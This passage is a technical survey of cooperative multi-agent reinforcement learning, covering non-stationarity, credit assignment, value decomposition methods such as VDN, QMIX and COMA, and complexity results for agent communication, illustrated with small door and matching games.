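Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds an optimal joint policy in every deterministic cooperative Markov game, and in Matignon and colleagues' tests it solved the climbing game every time. But it is unreliable when rewards are random. When the reward for both agents playing b was either 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7, the optimistic agents kept 14 as their estimate for b and found the true optimum in only 7 per cent of trials. Hysteretic Q-learning, which lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them, succeeded in 82 per cent of trials in that version, but never succeeded when every reward was random.

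Larger teams make this harder, because more agents explore at once. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.19 with two agents and 0.65 with ten. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger teams and added random rewards. Independent Q-learners found the best joint action in 100 per cent of trials with two agents and 98 per cent with three, but only 6 per cent with four and 10 per cent with five. Without random rewards, they succeeded every time at all four team sizes, so the failures came from the combination of noise and many learners.

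### What non-stationarity is not

An agent's rewards can vary even when its partners are not learning, because a partner's policy may be random but fixed. If A tosses a coin before every round and never learns, B's rewards for the left door are an irregular series of ones and zeros, but their average stays at 0.25. The policy π₋ᵢ in the formula for Rᵢ is constant, so Q-learning converges as usual. However, Matignon and colleagues note that an agent that suddenly earns less cannot tell whether a teammate has changed its policy or made one exploratory move, or whether the game itself is random. If the agent treats a single exploratory move as a new policy, its reaction disturbs its teammates in turn.

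The world may also drift. If parcels start arriving behind the left door nine times out of ten, B's rewards change although A's policy has not. The table entry goes out of date in the same way, but a lone robot would have this problem too. Unlike a drifting world, a learning partner changes partly in response to what the agent does, and it stops changing when training stops.

Partial observability differs from both because it concerns what an agent can perceive at one moment. Each problem can occur without the other.

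| | Partner's policy is fixed | Partner is still learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Every agent sees the state** | Neither problem: the matching game with a partner that always opens left | Non-stationarity only: the matching game with two learners |
| **The state is hidden from some agent** | Partial observability only: the door game when A always opens the door with the parcel | Both: the door game with two learners |

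In the door game with a fixed A, each door is always worth 0.5 to B. B's table converges, as the theorem guarantees, but the team earns only half of what a central controller would. In the matching game with two learners, the team can earn the full reward of 1, but B's table may shift many times before it does. When training ends, every task in the right-hand column moves to the left-hand one, so non-stationarity from learning disappears but partial observability remains.

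Partial observability and non-stationarity make each other worse. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, describe a robot that receives a low shared reward because of a teammate beyond the range of its sensors. The robot cannot infer what went wrong, so it also cannot tell whether the teammate's policy has changed.

### Are they really one problem?

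A serious objection to drawing the table at all is that non-stationarity can be treated as partial observability in a larger model. The agent cannot see its partner's current policy, so that policy can count as part of a hidden state. If the state includes everything that determines the partner's behaviour, such as its policy, stored data and exploration rate, then the partner's learning rule becomes part of the transition function, which no longer changes.

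This objection is formally correct and useful. Foerster and colleagues build on hyper Q-learning, an earlier method that takes a similar approach. Each agent infers its partners' policies from their behaviour and adds the estimate to its state, which makes the problem stationary but much larger. Fingerprints apply the same idea with less computation. The objection also explains why recurrent networks performed fairly well without fixes, since memory is the standard way to handle hidden state.

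But the larger model does not meet a condition of Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem, which requires infinitely many visits to every row of the table. The parcel goes behind the left door again and again, so a robot can try every action in that state as often as it likes. A partner's policy at a particular moment in training may occur only once, so a table with a separate row for each stage of the partner's learning would contain rows that the agent visits a single time. To make progress, the agent has to generalise from the partner's earlier policies to its present one, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can.

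The hidden part of the state also depends on what the agent does. B's choice of door affects what A learns, though not where the parcel is. If A models B in the same way, B also has to infer A's model of B, which leads back to the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

The remedies differ as well. Holding A's policy fixed removes the non-stationarity from the door game, but B still cannot see the parcel. Letting B see the parcel solves that problem, but A's policy can still change. One mathematical model can represent both problems, but a proposal that solves one may not help with the other.

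### How serious it is in practice

The proofs that independent learners converge cover narrow classes of games, such as the repeated one-step games of Claus and Boutilier and the deterministic games of distributed Q-learning. In many larger experiments, independent learners have performed better than these proofs would suggest.

In the best-known example, *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave each agent its own copy of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. PPO limits how far a policy can move in one update by removing the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2. They tested it on StarCraft II battles in which each unit is an agent with limited sight. After 10 million steps, independent PPO won 80, 60 and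 90 per cent of its test games on three hard maps. A version with a centralised critic, which should make learning more stationary because it takes the full state as input, won 0, 9 and 80 per cent.

Without limits on its updates, the method did poorly on all six maps in that comparison, and lowering the learning rate did not restore its performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limits reduce some forms of non-stationarity by suppressing catastrophic updates. This is plausible, because if each agent's policy changes only a little, so do the average rewards and transitions that the other agents experience. But they measured win rates, not how much each agent's rewards and transitions changed, so their experiment cannot separate this effect from the ordinary benefits of PPO for a single learner. The agents also shared network parameters, so they were not fully independent,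 and the win rates for the centralised critic came from another group's paper. However, in Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' own implementation, critics that used the full state also did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

Independent PPO also still suffered from relative overgeneralisation in a stag hunt, where the team is penalised when too few agents try to catch the prey. The StarCraft battles seem not to have posed this problem, perhaps because agents that act over many steps can split one difficult joint decision into a series of easier ones.

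*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) suggests that a moving target can still matter on the same kind of task. Jo, Lee and Han trained two agents on a game with three good joint actions, worth 8, 7 and 6. After training converged, they changed the rewards so that the third was worth 8 and the first only 6. QMIX, a widely used CTDE method, failed both before and after the change. WQMIX, an improved version, failed to move to the new optimum. Their own method, S2Q, also keeps track of the second- and third-best joint actions, and it switched quickly. On six difficult StarCraft maps, S2Q won 73.4 per cent of games on average, against 43.9 per cent for QMIX.

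The rewards in this game were changed by hand, not by partners learning, so the results show that the older methods cannot follow a moving optimum, but not how often partners' learning moves it. The StarCraft runs are closer to the real situation. On one map, moving away from the enemy looked best early in training, and attacking became better only as the agents improved. All these methods train with pooled information, so such shifts can cause problems even for agents that do not learn independently.

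A good score at the end of training can also hide how much a policy depends on the partners it trained with. Tessera and colleagues found in 2025 that agents that adapt to each other can learn brittle conventions, which fail with partners that do not adapt. In the matching game, two robots that trained together meet every time. But each door becomes the convention in about half of all training runs, so only about half of the pairs from separate runs will choose the same door. The other pairs will never meet if neither robot keeps learning.

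## Dimension explosion and credit assignment

An independent learner struggles with changing partners because its table leaves out their actions. A table with an entry for every joint action would include them, but it soon becomes too large to fill in, a problem called dimension explosion. Separate tables stay small, but each agent must then guess whose action earned a shared reward, which is the credit assignment problem. Most remedies fall between these two approaches, and the best-known ones use no messages.

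### Counting the possibilities

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, while separate tables for the agents would list only 50 actions in total. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) introduced StarCraft II battles that became a standard test, including one in which 27 marines fight 30 enemy marines. Each marine can move in four directions, stop, do nothing or attack one of the 30 enemies, which makes 36 actions per marine and about 10⁴² joint actions. Many of these are unavailable at any given moment because a marine can attack only enemies in range.

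Observations and histories multiply as well. The table assumes that each agent can receive two different observations.

| | One agent | Ten agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Actions at one step | 5 | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 |
| Observations at one step | 2 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Observation histories over five steps | 2⁵ = 32 | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |

The quantities in the first two rows grow only with the number of agents, but histories also grow with time. A neural network can handle the histories by generalising between similar ones, but a central network still needs an output for each of the 9,765,625 joint actions.

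### Who earned the reward?

Papoudakis and colleagues note that a method for assigning credit must reward the agents that contributed without punishing those that acted optimally. Independent learners do punish agents that acted optimally, as the matching game illustrates. Suppose both robots have nearly settled on the left door, with table entries of 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, and a learning rate of 0.5. In round 1, robot B experiments with the right door.

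| Round | A opens | B opens | Reward | A's entries afterwards (left, right) | B's entries afterwards (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | 0 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.25 |
| 2 | right | left | 0 | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.25 |
| 3 | left | left | 1 | 0.725, 0.25 | 0.725, 0.25 |

A followed the convention in round 1, but its entry for left fell below its entry for right, so it switched and the team lost a second round.

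*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017) describes a soccer team of two learners that share a reward for goals. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player can learn to stop shooting and never improve. The paper calls this the lazy agent problem and reports it even in a centralised learner that chose both agents' actions.

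### One network for every agent

The simplest remedy is parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network. In a ten-agent game, that network then learns from the experience of all ten agents at each step. The agents can still behave differently because each one gives the network its own observations, usually with a number that identifies the agent. Sharing greatly reduces the number of parameters to learn, though the number of joint actions stays the same.

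Sharing one network also solves the matching game. Both robots have the same blank observation, so without identifying numbers the network picks the same best door for both. For the same reason, the team would fail if it were rewarded for opening different doors.

Sunehag and colleagues found that sharing a network between agents can help or hurt. In Fetch, two agents carry objects back and forth. On a map with a single corridor, agents with separate networks became lazy, while agents that shared a network and were told their roles learned the task perfectly. In Checkers, one agent earned ten times as much as the other for the same apple, and sharing caused problems because the two agents needed very different value estimates.

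Later work tries to keep the efficiency of parameter sharing without making all agents alike. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) note in *Prism* that full sharing often leads agents to behave uniformly. Their method breaks the shared weights into common directions, and each agent learns a mask that sets how strongly it uses each one. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures how much the agents differ, lets similar ones share a network, and revises the groups during training.

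### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition addresses both difficulties at once. Sunehag and colleagues' version, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the team's value is a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Each agent's network estimates values for its own actions from its own history. During training, the algorithm adds up the values of the chosen actions, compares the total with a new estimate based on the team reward, and passes the error back through the sum to every network. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value from its own network. Ten agents with five actions each need to check only 50 values in total.

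The agents' individual actions are correct only if together they form the best joint action, a requirement known as the individual-global-max condition. Modeling the team's value as the sum of the agents' values always meets this condition. The sum also assigns credit, because each agent's network can predict only the part of the reward that its own history and actions explain. In the Fetch environment, the whole team received every reward, but each agent's learned value rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries.

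However, a sum can't represent every game. In the first payoff below, from Rashid and colleagues, agent 1 gains 1 by switching from x to y if agent 2 plays x, but gains 7 if agent 2 plays y. A sum would make these two gains equal. The fitted columns give the closest possible values when all joint actions count equally.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | First payoff | Closest sum (VDN) | Second payoff | Closest monotonic mix (QMIX) |
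|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| x, y | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| y, x | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| y, y | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |

VDN still picks the best joint action here, but it estimates the action's value as 6.5 instead of 8. This error led to a worse choice when Rashid and colleagues let agent 1 first choose between this game and one that always gives a reward of 7. VDN chose the game worth 7, while their own method, QMIX, chose the game worth 8. In the matching game, the closest sum is ½ in every cell, so as long as the robots choose at random, VDN favours neither door any more than independent learning does.

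QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network that has non-negative weights, so raising one agent's value never lowers the total. This is enough to satisfy the individual-global-max condition. Other networks compute the mixing weights from the full state, and the agents need neither these networks nor the state after training.

QMIX can represent the first payoff but not the second, in which agent 1 should play x if agent 2 plays x, and y if agent 2 plays y. Its monotonic mixing has to rank each agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agent does. QMIX still finds the best joint action here, but it can fail badly in other games. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests a game that pays 12 if both agents choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX valued the first action at about −5 for each agent and settled for a payoff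 of 0, the same trap as in the climbing game.

Hu and colleagues then removed the restriction on the weights, and the method found the 12. They proved that in one-step games, if agents mostly choose the actions they currently value most, any solution that fits the payoffs but leads to a worse joint action is unstable, so learning moves away from it. The unrestricted version also beat QMIX on hard StarCraft maps and in simulated football. In those tests they also changed the learning target and added a bonus for exploring, so the gain does not come from removing the restriction alone.

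### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Another way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. An older technique, difference rewards, takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the reward it would have received if the agent had taken some default action. This requires a simulator or a model of the reward, as well as a choice of default action.

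Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with an actor-critic method called COMA. It trains a centralised critic Q(s, a) on the full state and the joint action, and gives each agent i its own measure of how good its action was:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

The sum runs over all actions aᵢ′ available to agent i, with the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed. It is the team's expected value if agent i resampled its action from its policy.

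In the matching game, suppose each robot opens left with probability 0.9, but A opens left and B opens right, so the reward is 0. The team's average reward is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a method that compares the result with this average gives both robots a score of −0.82. With an accurate critic, COMA assigns most of the blame to B, which made the unusual choice. A's score is 0 − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) = −0.1, and B's is 0 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = −0.9.

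COMA also limits the size of the critic. The network takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated, so it has 5 outputs instead of 9,765,625. But in Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft tests, COMA did much worse than QMIX, VDN and even independent Q-learning. They attribute this to COMA's need for fresh experience, since the other three can reuse stored data.

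COMA's formula has lasted better than the method itself. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) adapts counterfactual credit to actions such as steering angles, which have no finite list of alternatives. Value decomposition is still in common use. *Coordination Matters* (2026) evaluates VDN and QMIX alongside independent Q-learning and newer actor-critic methods, and *QSIM* (2026) corrects overestimated values in several decomposition methods. *SACHI* (2026) and *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) both add information exchange between agents to value decomposition, so in these designs communication supplements the remedy for credit assignment rather than replacing it.

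### What messages add to both problems

Messages make each agent's input longer. If ten agents broadcast one bit each, every agent receives nine extra bits, and a lookup table needs 2⁹ = 512 times as many rows. A neural network needs only nine more inputs, but it has to learn what they mean. Sunehag and colleagues found that connections between agents' networks made learning more complex, though they were very useful in Checkers.

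Messages also add choices. An agent with five actions that also sends a one-bit message has ten combinations to choose from. Ten such agents have 10¹⁰ joint choices, 1,024 times as many as without messages. Separate network outputs for the action and the message can cut each agent's outputs from ten to seven, but the number of joint choices stays the same. Choosing recipients adds more. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam et al., 2026) counts 2^(N(N−1)) possible patterns of who writes to whom among N agents, which is about 10²⁷ for ten agents.

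The larger space may still be worth searching. In the door game, a one-bit message from A to B raises the number of deterministic joint policies from 8 to 64. Two of the 64 earn the full reward of 1, while none of the original 8 earns more than ½.

Messages also need credit. Suppose the parcel is on the left, A opens left and B opens right. A may have sent the wrong signal, or B may have misread the right one, and the reward is 0 either way. If the robots have not yet agreed on a code, neither is really at fault, and either could fix the problem by changing its half of the code. Foerster and colleagues point out that early methods that trained messages by passing gradients between agents did not address credit assignment.

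*Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (Vanneste and De Schepper, 2020) treats credit for communication as a separate problem and applies COMA's reasoning to messages. Vora and colleagues do this for each message separately. Their critic estimates the receiver's value with all the messages it got, then again without one sender's message, and credits that sender with the difference. They tested the method in a game where pursuers have to surround evaders. With 40 pursuers, the method caught 93 per cent of the evaders, but only 18 per cent with a standard calculation in place of this one. With 20 pursuers the drop was smaller, from 94 to 72 per cent.

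Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, score a message by how much it raises the value of the receiver's best action. In the door game, a clear signal from A raises that value from ½ to 1, so the message scores ½. The score relies on a critic's estimates. If these hardly depend on messages, every message scores close to zero and the sender has nothing to learn from, so Amoh et al. penalise the critic when this happens. They name both changing partners and credit assignment as fundamental challenges, but offer communication as a solution only to the first.

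### Can communication shrink the action space?

Most of the methods in Wittner's survey offer little evidence that communication helps with growing action spaces. According to Wittner, broadcasting to every agent gives a wider view of the state, but the overhead rises quickly with the number of agents. Attention lets receivers give more weight to useful messages, and communication graphs limit who talks to whom, but both mainly reduce overhead that communication itself introduces.

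Role-based and hierarchical methods divide the task into subtasks, which can reduce the number of joint actions the team has to compare. If ten agents with five actions each split into two groups of five whose tasks do not interact, the team has to compare 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 combinations instead of 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. This reduction comes from the division itself, so the agents do not need messages if the designer fixes the roles in advance. Messages help when the best division changes from moment to moment and some agent has to announce it.

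The strongest support comes from an older technique that Rashid and colleagues discuss, the coordination graph. It splits the team's reward into terms that each involve only a few agents. Suppose ten agents, each with five actions, stand in a line, and each term involves two neighbours. For each of agent 2's actions, agent 1 computes the best value it can achieve, and it sends agent 2 those five numbers. Agent 2 adds the term it shares with agent 3 and sends agent 3 five new numbers, and so on. Each of the nine links requires 25 comparisons, so 225 are enough to find the best joint action, which the agents recover by passing the choices back. The messages replace a search through 9,765,625 combinations. But the method requires knowing or learning which agents depend on each other, and its advantage disappears if every agent's reward depends on every other agent's action.

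Agents can also choose one after another, as in Amoh and colleagues' method, where each agent receives messages from those that chose before it. Each agent then compares only its own five actions. However, if the tenth agent's best action depends on all the earlier choices, its value estimate must cover 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations. The number of possible network inputs grows instead of the number of outputs, so the network can generalise across combinations, but the last agent has to wait for the other nine to choose.

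## The argument that sharing observations removes partial observability

The usual argument that communication solves partial observability has four premises:

1. What one agent cannot see, its teammates have seen.
2. Messages can carry what they saw.
3. Sending is free, and messages arrive at once and intact.
4. The receivers know how to use them.

If all four hold, every agent can act on the team's combined observations, so the team can do anything that one agent with the same information could do. In the door game, robot A reports where the parcel is, robot B opens that door, and the reward rises from ½ to 1.

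### Why full reports are best when messages are free

Pynadath and Tambe turned this reasoning into a proof. Their model is a Dec-POMDP in which each agent also has a set of possible messages. At each time step, the agents observe and send messages, then read the messages and act. The team's reward is the sum of an action reward and a message reward. The message reward is never positive, so a message can be worth sending only because of the actions it leads to. Communication is free if the message reward is always zero.

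They also assume that agents remember everything they have seen and heard, that each can send its whole observation as a message, and that everyone knows messages arrive instantly and correctly. Under these conditions, they prove that a team whose members report every observation and act as well as possible on the reports does at least as well as a team with any other message policy.

The proof shows that agents who share every observation can simulate any other message policy. Suppose a team earns an expected reward of K under some other policy, in which agents may keep quiet, summarise or even lie. If the agents instead report every observation, each receiver knows what the senders saw and what their old message rules were, so it can work out which messages they would have sent. The first message depends only on the sender's first observation. Later messages may also depend on messages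 the sender would have received earlier, which the receiver has already worked out. The receiver can therefore reconstruct the history it would have had under the old policy and take the same action. The team acts exactly as before and still earns K, because the additional messages do not reduce the reward. The best policy with full reports must therefore earn at least K.

For example, suppose A used to say "right" when it saw the parcel on the left, and B knew to open the opposite door. If A switches to honest reports, B hears "left", works out that A would previously have said "right", and still opens the left door.

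### The team as a single agent

Once all the agents report everything they observe, they share one history of joint observations. If they agreed on a joint policy in advance, each can work out the joint action for that history and carry out its own part. The team can then do exactly what a central controller could. That controller faces a Markov decision process if the pooled observations determine the state, and a POMDP otherwise.

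Pynadath and Tambe use this translation to classify the planning problem with free messages. A single agent is a team of one, so the translation also works in reverse, and planning for the team is exactly as hard as planning for one agent. Their full finite-horizon classification is below, and every entry is a completeness result.

| | Individual observability | Collective observability | Collective partial observability | Non-observability |
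|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages that may have a price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Free communication changes only the two middle columns, because agents have nothing useful to report when each of them already sees the state or when none of them sees anything.

The drop from NEXP to P is less dramatic than it looks, because the theory measures running time against the size of the problem's description, including transition and observation tables that cover every joint action and joint observation. For ten agents with five actions and two possible observations each, the observation table has 5¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 10 billion entries for every state. The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of agents: ten robots on a grid of 100 squares have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations of positions. Free messages remove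 the extra difficulty of agents acting on different information, but they don't remove this exponential growth.

These classifications do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many finer hardness results assumed. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives examples of results that relied on it, such as lower bounds for finding groups of mutually connected points in a network. Any lower bound for planning that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support. But the PSPACE and NEXP results rest on translations between problems, and the proof that P and NEXP differ needs no unproved assumption. The refutation does not make planners faster in practice, because OpenAI's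 algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

### What no teammate has seen

The proof covers teams whose pooled observations do not determine the state. When these agents share all their observations, the state is still only partially observable, but they all have the same uncertainty about it.

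Suppose A's sensor in the door game is right only 80 per cent of the time. Without messages, the team still earns at most ½ on average. If A can send B a message without a penalty, both can open the door that A's sensor indicates, and the team earns 0.8 on average. No message can raise this to 1, because neither agent knows for certain where the parcel is.

Giving B an equally good, independent sensor does not help a team that already shares its readings. The two readings agree in 68 per cent of rounds, including the 64 per cent in which both are right and the robots find the parcel. The readings disagree in the remaining 32 per cent, and a guess then succeeds half the time. The team therefore succeeds in 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 of rounds, the same as with one sensor. If the robots cannot communicate, each should follow its own reading, and the team earns 0.64, so the messages still add 0.16. A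 third robot with the same kind of sensor would allow a majority vote, which is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

Similarly, in the tiger problem, two agents that report every noise always hold the same belief, so neither has to guess what the other heard. But when they hear the tiger behind different doors, they believe both doors are equally likely to hide it, and both may have to keep listening.

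More or better sensors can remove the remaining uncertainty. Pynadath and Tambe point out that designers have much to gain from adding agents whose job is to observe because, if messages are free, a team that becomes collectively observable moves from the PSPACE entry in the table to the P entry.

The argument also fails if the channel is too narrow. Suppose there are four doors, A sees which one hides the parcel, and A can send B only one of two messages. B can respond to two messages with at most two different doors, so the team earns at most ½. It would earn ¼ with no message and 1 with four possible messages. The theorem does not apply because A cannot send its whole observation. The designers or the agents have to decide which distinctions are worth sending.

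### Messages with a price

Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that communication is rarely free in real tasks. Goldman and Zilberstein write that a penalty on communication may represent bandwidth, the risk of revealing information to competitors, or the work of computing the message.

Suppose that A's sensor in the door game is perfect again, but each message reduces the team's reward by c. If A always reports, the team earns 1 − c, which is more than the ½ it earns without messages only if c is below ½. A can do better by reporting only when the parcel is on the right. B then treats silence as "left", and the team loses c only half the time.

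| A's message policy | Expected reward | At c = 0.2 | At c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always report | 1 − c | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Report only "right" | 1 − c/2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With the silent code, communicating is better than not communicating whenever the message penalty c is below 1. The code also outperforms full reporting whenever c is positive, so the theorem about full reports fails in this game for any such c. The proof breaks down at the step where the imitating team sends additional messages, because these now lower its return.

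The penalty for sending messages also makes planning hard again. The planner has to decide when each agent should send, which depends on the agent's private observations and on how its partner will interpret both messages and silence. If the penalty is high enough, silence is always best, so an algorithm that could plan quickly for every penalty would also plan quickly for teams without messages. This is why the first two rows of the complexity table are identical.

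This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Pynadath and Tambe found that communication can make planning much easier, but Goldman and Zilberstein concluded that it does not change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered. Pynadath and Tambe's easier cases assume free messages, whereas Goldman and Zilberstein's conclusion is about messages that may carry a penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein themselves note that the problem is P-complete if free messages reveal the whole state, and Pynadath and Tambe's table includes the NEXP result for messages with a penalty.

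Goldman and Zilberstein also show that messages can be treated as actions. They add one bit to the state, which switches the world between a talking mode and an acting mode. In the talking mode, an agent acts by naming its observation, and the only effect is that the other agent receives that observation. This turns a collectively observable team with messages into one without them, whose members inform each other through their actions. The translation requires that agents send only observations and that all messages carry the same penalty.

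#### What to say when all messages cost the same

For this setting, Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the team is collectively observable and all messages cost the same, no set of messages allows a better joint policy than the set of observations. When the agents exchange observations, they learn the whole state, so a richer message could add nothing, and a less detailed one would cost just as much. The agents also need to send only their latest observations, since older ones add no information about the current state.

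The result also covers other messages that designers often use, including commitments about what the sender will do, instructions to the receiver, and feedback on the receiver's behaviour. None of them can raise the reward of the best joint policy above what sharing observations achieves. They may still make a good policy easier to compute, which is a reason to use them as approximations.

The theorem doesn't hold when some messages reduce the reward more than others. A robot that knows its position on a grid might send only one coordinate, or only its distance from an agreed landmark, if that reduces the reward less than sending both coordinates. In the door game, suppose A sees both the parcel's door and its colour, and each bit it sends reduces the reward by c. A earns 1 − 2c if it always reports the full observation, but 1 − c if it reports only the door.

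Planning is not always NEXP-complete when messages reduce the team's reward. In Goldman and Zilberstein's grid problem, where neither robot affects the other's movements or readings, it is only NP-complete. Each exchange reveals the whole state to both robots, so they can forget everything earlier. Until the next exchange, a robot needs only the last shared state, its own position and the time, so its policy is short enough to write down in polynomial time.

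#### Deciding when to send

Pynadath and Tambe tested simple rules for when to send a message on a task with two helicopters, an escort and a transport. The escort can destroy an enemy radar at an unknown place on the route. The transport has to fly low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone. It may notice the destruction itself, with a probability that the researchers varied, or the escort may send a "clear" message at a penalty between 0 and 1.

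The baseline for each rule was a policy that sends the message only if the expected gain at that moment exceeds the penalty for sending it. Across 121 combinations of penalty and visibility, always sending the message did no better than never sending it. The two rules lost an average of 0.161 and 0.160 of expected reward relative to the baseline, and at worst 1.000 and 0.700. A third rule roughly estimated the message's value by multiplying the probability that the agents would miscoordinate by the reward they would lose if they did, and sent the message if the result exceeded the penalty. In the better of its two settings, this rule lost 0.063 on average and 0.587 at worst.

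The comparison policy took a lot of computation, because the number of sequences of states and observations it must consider grows exponentially with the horizon. It was also suboptimal when the transport was likely to notice the radar's destruction. In that case, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step, infer from the transport's position whether it was still flying low, and send the message only if it was.

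### Lost messages and unknown codes

Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive, that the sender knows they have arrived, that the receiver knows the sender knows, and so on. This shared knowledge can matter as much as the arrival.

Suppose the team in the door game now loses 10 whenever the robots open different doors, and each message from A has a 20 per cent chance of getting lost. B opens the left door if it hears nothing. If A always opens the door with the parcel, the team earns 1 when the parcel is on the left and an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 when it is on the right. The overall average is −0.1, so the robots do better to ignore the channel and both open the left door, which earns ½ on average.

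If A knew when a message got lost, it could open the left door along with B and avoid the penalty, and the team would earn 0.9 over the same channel. An acknowledgement from B would not fully solve the problem, because B could not be sure that the acknowledgement had arrived. Repetition helps more. If A sends three copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.008, and the team earns 0.956. But this uses three times as many transmissions and may take longer.

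The proofs also build in the fourth premise, that receivers know how to use a message, because the planner chooses the agents' message rules and action rules together before they start. If A and B chose their codes independently in the original door game, the codes would disagree half the time. The agents would always open different doors when their codes disagreed, so they would earn ½ on average, no more than without messages. The theorems prove that a good code exists, but they don't show whether learning agents will find one.

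### Delayed sharing and common information

Messages may also be late. Suppose the robots play the door game repeatedly, and after each round the parcel moves to the other door with probability 0.1. If A's reports reach B one round late, B opens the right door with probability 0.9. If they arrive two rounds late, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the parcel's place is chosen independently every round, a late report doesn't help B find it.

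Control theorists have long studied teams that share everything after a fixed delay, so that at each step only the most recent observations are private. In 2013, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published a general method for such teams, known as the common-information approach.

The method introduces an imaginary coordinator that sees only the information common to all the agents. It gives each agent a prescription, a rule for turning private information into an action, because it does not know the private information it would need to choose the actions itself. The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a belief about the state and the private information, so single-agent methods apply. No real coordinator is necessary, since every agent can work out the prescriptions from the common information.

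In the door game without messages, the coordinator sees nothing and can only choose among the same eight pairs of policies. A free report makes A's observation common, so no private information remains and the coordinator can name the door. Pynadath and Tambe use this reduction.

Delayed sharing falls between these two cases. The table counts the prescriptions in the tiger problem, with its three actions and two possible noises.

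| Sharing | Private noise sequences after four rounds of listening | Prescriptions for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1 (nothing is private) | 3 |
| One step late | 2 | 3² = 9 |
| Two steps late | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 |
| Nothing | 16 | 3¹⁶, or about 43 million |

With a fixed delay, the number of prescriptions does not grow with the length of the game. So even a late report makes planning easier, whether or not it helps the receiver choose its next action.

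The coordinator still needs a belief, which creates a further problem if it depends on the strategies the agents used earlier. Suppose A moves a marker after seeing the parcel, and B later sees the marker. What B should conclude depends on A's rule for moving it. A planner looking for the best rule then has to consider every past rule together with every future response, so the search becomes very large again.

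### When learning to communicate is tractable

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, use this approach to ask when a team can efficiently learn both how to act and what to send. In their model, the agents share some information without penalty, such as everything one step late, and can choose to share more with a penalty.

Their main condition concerns the baseline's information structure, meaning who knows what and when. A structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action influences another agent, the second agent knows what the first knew when it acted. Sharing everything one step late is quasi-classical, because B has received everything A knew by the time A's action can affect B. The marker example is not, because B sees the marker but not what A saw.

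Liu and colleagues add several other conditions and show that, for most of them, planning can be hard without that condition even when the others hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Worst case without it |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline sharing is quasi-classical | If additional messages are expensive, the team may be unable to improve a bad structure | PSPACE-hard |
| Agents decide what to share using only common information | Otherwise the decision to send can itself be a signal | NP-hard |
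| Agents don't share or reuse actions that had no effect on the state | Sharing such an action can make an agent's past strategy matter to others | NP-hard |
| If any one agent's observations are left out, the others' still distinguish any two beliefs about the state | Otherwise an agent's influence can be invisible to its teammates | PSPACE-hard |

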